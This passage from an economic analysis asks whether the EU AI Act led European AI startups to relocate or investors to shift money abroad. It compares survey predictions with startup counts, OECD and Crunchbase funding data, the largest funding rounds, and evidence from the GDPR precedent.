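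If many founders had made the same choice, health startups should have become a small part of the German list. In 2025 it had 110 startups in health and social work, 12% of the total and more than in any other single industry. Only the group serving several industries was larger, with 158. Interface's *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), which draws on data about 24,468 companies, lists healthcare and life sciences among the five markets with the most AI startup activity in the EU. Novak also reports that the number of new German health startups rose in 2025.

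So startups did not leave health in general. Some may still have dropped certain kinds of health software without changing the total. For example, a company that stopped developing software that predicts brain pressure but kept software that books appointments could still count as a health startup. The list grew fastest in generative AI, with about 130% more startups in 2025 than the year before, but the technology itself explains that growth better than the Act does.

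### Asking for a pause

Prominent companies did protest. At the end of June 2025, dozens of European startups, including Synthesia, Lovable and Voi, published an open letter demanding that the EU pause enforcement of the Act. A few days later, more than 45 business leaders from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition brought together by the American investor General Catalyst, asked for a two-year "clock stop" on both the rules for general-purpose models and the high-risk duties. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) lists the founders of Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Mirakl and Personio among the signatories, alongside large companies like Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa.

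The letters show that worry about the Act extended beyond the 2022 survey's small, self-selected sample. They are weaker evidence of an exodus, because companies that are about to leave the EU have little reason to lobby over its rules. Weber of Mirakl told Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90% of the Act. His main objection was that a company that substantially modifies somebody else's AI system becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, and nobody could tell him what "substantial" meant. That is a reason to want a better law. The companies got part of what they asked for when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, though the rules for general-purpose models started on time.

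### Why more startups talk of leaving than leave

In surveys, between 12% and 38% of startups have said that they would leave or consider it, depending on the year and the question. On the German list, between 0% and 4% moved their headquarters in any one year. Part of the gap arises because the surveys set no deadline for leaving, while the list counts moves per year. At the three-year average rate, it would take about eight years for 12% of the listed startups to move, for whatever reason. If the higher rate of 2023–2024 had continued, it would have taken a little over three.

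The rest of the gap has more to do with how people answer surveys. Ticking a box is easy, while moving a company is expensive and means losing staff and customers. Langdock paid millions just to change its parent company. The respondents in 2022 also knew that the organisers would take the results to Brussels. Founders who disliked the draft could protest most strongly by answering "we relocate", even if they had no plan to move.

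None of this proves that the founders were bluffing. The rules became milder in some respects and the hardest ones have not started, so some founders who meant to leave may be waiting. Leaving is also more common among companies that have already succeeded. In Draghi's figures, nearly 30% of unicorns moved, compared with about 10% of scaleups. A startup with eight employees in 2022 may not have had an American investor to follow or an American office to move into. If it grows, it may get both around the time the high-risk duties begin. If it then leaves, it will be very hard to tell whether the reason was the duties or its American ties.

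## Did investors move their money?

*AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports, using data from the startup database Crunchbase, that European startups raised $25 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that AI companies received a record 75% of it. Investors are therefore still funding European AI. But the investors in the 2022 survey were comparing European AI with the alternatives, and Europe can raise more money while falling further behind the US.

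The 15 investors had expected money to move to AI startups abroad and to European startups outside AI. They had also expected high-risk startups to lose funding and value. Till Klein told Science|Business that the result could be "less investment available for AI start-ups within Europe". appliedAI also reported that investors would back fewer disruptive products and more incremental ones (modest improvements with a defined use).

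### Europe's share of the world total

In 2021, 53% of the world's investment in AI startups went to the US, 23% to China and 6% to the EU, according to OECD figures in the survey report's foreword. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives later shares in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The US share is 75%, China's is 5% and the EU's is again 6%.

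| Venture capital for AI companies, $ billion | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 257.3 | 258.7 | +0.5% |
| To companies in the US | about 136 | 194 | about +42% |
| To companies in the EU | about 15 | 15.8 | little or none |
| To companies in China | about 59 | 13.9 | about −77% |
| From investors in the EU, to companies anywhere | 14.8 | 13.8 | −7% |

The 2021 amounts for the US, the EU and China are estimates, calculated by applying the old shares to the OECD's current world total for that year. In 2022 the OECD put that total at only $207 billion, but its data provider often adds deals later. With the old total, EU companies would have received about $12 billion in 2021, and the 2025 figure would be about a quarter higher than that. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

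The last row comes from *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026), which reports "no rebound above the 2021 level" in its EU figures. These figures show what investors in EU countries put into AI companies anywhere in the world, not what European startups received. The total was $14.8 billion in 2021, $10.6 billion in 2024 and $13.8 billion in 2025. The data provider's own EU total is about 2.8 times as high, and Bertamini and colleagues could not reconcile the two. Both series were 6% to 7% below their 2021 level in 2025, so the finding holds whichever is right.

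The dip in between is not clear evidence of the withdrawal predicted in the survey, because world funding for AI also halved, to $123.6 billion in 2023, before it recovered.

Bertamini and colleagues also explain why shares can mislead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models, the Claude models' share of comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4% in the summer of 2024, mainly because new models had joined. Their win rate hardly changed once the researchers held the opponents and the mix of Claude models fixed. Europe's share of AI funding can likewise fall whenever an American company raises a very large round, even if nothing changes in Europe.

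### Where European investors put their money

S&P Global (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether European money went abroad. In 2025, private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in EU AI companies, 83.3% more than the year before, and $6.21 billion in American ones. Without an earlier figure for the American investments, these numbers don't show whether money shifted between the two, but the firms did not retreat from European AI that year.

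The number of deals at home fell from 438 to 392, so the increase came from larger rounds. The two largest for EU AI companies were $1.99 billion for Mistral, a French developer of language models, and $695 million for Helsing, a German defence company. If the $6.8 billion includes both rounds in full, they account for most of the increase. S&P Global seems to count whole rounds. It lists a $750 million round for the American chip company Groq as the largest EU investment in the US, although a German fund was only one of the participants. European funds therefore probably sent less than $6.21 billion of their own money to the US.

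*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2022 that any flight of capital from the EU would partly correct itself. Investors who leave for higher returns elsewhere compete for the same deals and push those returns down. Regulation can also keep new competitors out, which makes profits more secure for companies that succeed in the EU.

The expectation that investors would turn to startups outside AI has proved the least accurate. According to the OECD, AI's share of all venture capital worldwide rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025. Such shares depend heavily on which startups count as AI companies, now that so many describe themselves that way. AI World's *AI investment in the west* (2026) counted only funding rounds labelled as AI in Crunchbase and found that they made up about 7% of American rounds in 2019 and 5% to 6% in 2023 and 2024. The EU's share followed a similar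 path, and the AI Act can't easily explain a trend found in both places because it applies mainly in the EU.

### A few very large rounds

The OECD series ends in 2025, and the newer figures use other definitions. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) cites Atomico, a London venture capital firm, for its 2026 total, which covers European startups of all kinds. The newer figures also count the UK as part of Europe. The UK received $7.5 billion of the $25 billion that Crunchbase recorded for the third quarter, and almost half of the total in the monthly market data behind Euronews' *Which European countries are winning the tech funding race?* (2026).

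Four companies raised close to 40% of the funding in Europe that quarter. One of them, the data centre company Nscale, is British. The table lists the largest recent funding rounds for EU companies reported by S&P Global, Dina and the news agency dpa (in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prognose*, November 2026).

| Company | What it makes | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Language models | €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) | 2026 |
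| Mistral (France) | Language models | $1.99 billion | 2025 |
| Helsing (Germany) | Defence software and weapons | $1.8 billion | 2026 |
| Neura Robotics (Germany) | Robots | Up to $1.4 billion | 2026 |
| Quantum Systems (Germany) | Drones | $1.1 to $1.2 billion | 2026 |
| Helsing (Germany) | Defence software and weapons | $695 million | 2025 |

Mistral accounted for nearly three quarters of the $4.8 billion raised in France in the third quarter of 2026, and the defence companies Helsing and Quantum Systems accounted for 60% of the $5 billion raised in Germany. The AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military or defence purposes, so investment in defence companies is weak evidence of how investors regard the law.

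Atomico expects German startups of all kinds to raise $13.4 billion in 2026, up from $7.1 billion in 2025. The three German rounds of more than a billion dollars make up about two thirds of that increase. The German Startups Association counts differently but also reports a rise, from €7.5 billion in all of 2025 to about €8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Smaller AI companies have also done better. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reported that the 935 startups on its 2025 list had raised €7.57 billion over ten years, including more than €2 billion between January and July 2025. The number that had raised more than €10 million grew by over 50% in a year, to 124. But it also found that many struggle to get late-stage funding.

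AI venture capital is concentrated in large deals worldwide, not only in Europe. In 2025, deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the total, and the five largest deals made up about a quarter. The median deal was $5 million.

### High-risk products and large models

No public dataset sorts startups' funding or valuations by risk class under the Act. Health is the nearest substitute, because many medical AI products are high-risk. However, the OECD gives only worldwide amounts for AI in health and biotechnology, which were $25 billion in 2021, about $12 billion in 2023 and $20 billion in 2025. Health AI has recovered less than AI as a whole. Because the OECD links the earlier peak to the pandemic and the weakness is worldwide, a similar dip among European health startups would not be evidence that the Act deterred investors.

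One German investor in the survey said high-risk products "might get no funding at all" and saw no trend towards investment in large models unless governments contributed. That view of large models was wrong within a year or two. Mistral's 2026 round was the largest venture round ever for a European company, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led Mistral's previous round. European investors are still cautious about this field, however. In 2025, 27.8% of EU investors' AI money went to IT infrastructure, a category that includes model developers, compared with more than 42% worldwide.

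Whether investors turned to incremental products is largely a matter of judgement. In 2025, for the first time, the appliedAI Institute's list included more German startups that build platforms for many uses (271) than ones that build single applications (267). This is some evidence against a turn to incremental products, but the lead is tiny, and a platform can be as unoriginal as any other product.

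### Did American companies gain most?

Funding did shift toward the US. American AI companies raised about nine times as much as EU ones in 2021 and about twelve times as much in 2025. For 2026, Atomico reports that investment in AI and computing capacity in Europe more than doubled to about €20 billion by September, while American companies raised $284 billion, 14 times as much. Atomico's count for Europe is evidently narrower than Crunchbase's, which has AI companies there raising $18.8 billion in one quarter. Europe has 7% of the world's computing capacity, compared with 72% for the US.

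The survey's respondents were therefore right about who would win, but the Act was probably not the main cause. China lost far more ground than Europe between 2021 and 2025, which the Act cannot explain. Much of the American lead also comes from two companies. OpenAI raised $110 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than Atomico's annual total for all European startups, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second. In the third quarter, when neither raised another round that large, North American AI companies raised about three times as much as European ones.

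OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to comply with the Act more easily than small European rivals, but that advantage cannot explain a $110 billion funding round.

### Separating the Act from the boom

The boom in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could easily hide a loss of investment caused by the Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after the startup survey closed. The investor survey ended in mid-November according to appliedAI's slides, but in early December according to its report, so at most a few investors answered after the release. Venture capital for generative AI then rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $35.3 billion in 2025.

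To find such a loss, researchers would have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what the same startups would have raised without the law. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares how funding changed in the EU with how it changed somewhere the law did not apply:

effect ≈ (EU after ÷ EU before) ÷ (US after ÷ US before) − 1

According to OECD figures, EU funding grew by about 2% between 2021 and 2025, while American funding grew by about 42%. EU funding was therefore about 28% lower in 2025 than if it had kept pace with American funding. This gap can't all be attributed to the Act, because it also reflects everything else that favoured American companies, including the rush to fund OpenAI and its rivals. The comparison isolates the Act's effect only if EU and American funding would have grown at the same rate without it. 2021 is also a poor baseline, since the Commission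 proposed the Act that April and investment was at a peak.

The UK may be a better comparison than the US because it is closer to the EU in size and business culture. Its AI companies received $13.8 billion in 2025, almost as much as those in all 27 EU countries, but three deals made up about half of that. American and British companies that sell in the EU must also comply with the Act, so it affects both groups to some extent.

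A stronger design would measure how the funding gap between high-risk and low-risk startups in the EU changed after a given date, then subtract the change in the same gap in the US. If funding for medical AI fell relative to marketing software by a similar amount in both places, the cause would probably be the market. If it fell further in the EU, the Act would be a plausible explanation, though changes to medical device rules could have the same effect.

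No study published by late 2026 appears to have made this comparison for the AI Act. Bertamini and colleagues included the Act in a statistical model, as one point in a policy score of 0 to 3 for each country, and found no association between the score and employment growth. But the score also counts national AI strategies, and they measured employment rather than funding. They also compared European AI hiring and employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three of their four annual designs failed the test for parallel trends before the release, which shows how hard it is to use that date as a dividing line.

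### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, offers a precedent. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in 24 EU countries, including the UK at the time, with those in US states from July 2017 to September 2018. They checked that deals in the EU and the US had followed similar trends before enforcement began, and controlled for economic conditions such as unemployment and interest rates. After May 2018, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%.

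The final version of the study used data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, monthly deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

These effects measure the change in the EU relative to the US. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap grows by two deals, although the EU lost only one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their estimates too high. The estimates may also be too low, if investors became more reluctant to fund American companies that served European customers. Crunchbase covers only part of the market. Less investment also isn't necessarily bad for society, if some of the lost companies would have done harm.

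A later study by the same three economists and Mario Leccese, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), found that deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the US, while EU investors did not significantly reduce their deals at home. The decline in American-led deals cost the EU about $1.6 billion a year and eased over time. If the AI Act had a similar effect, the first sign would be fewer American investors in European rounds, and the appliedAI survey's question about moving money out of Europe was the wrong way to detect it.

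*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), the final version of the first study, found that the GDPR had much smaller effects between its adoption and its enforcement than afterward. For companies that sell to other businesses, deals began to fall only when enforcement started. More than 90% of the startups on the German list sell to businesses, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Any comparable loss of investment may therefore still be to come.

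The AI Act's effect on deals would probably be smaller overall than the GDPR's, because the GDPR affects almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on a minority of AI companies. If 18% of startups were high-risk, the share appliedAI classified as clearly high-risk in 2023, and they lost 26% of their deals, total AI deals would fall by about 5%. A loss of that size would be very hard to see in national funding totals that a single round can double.
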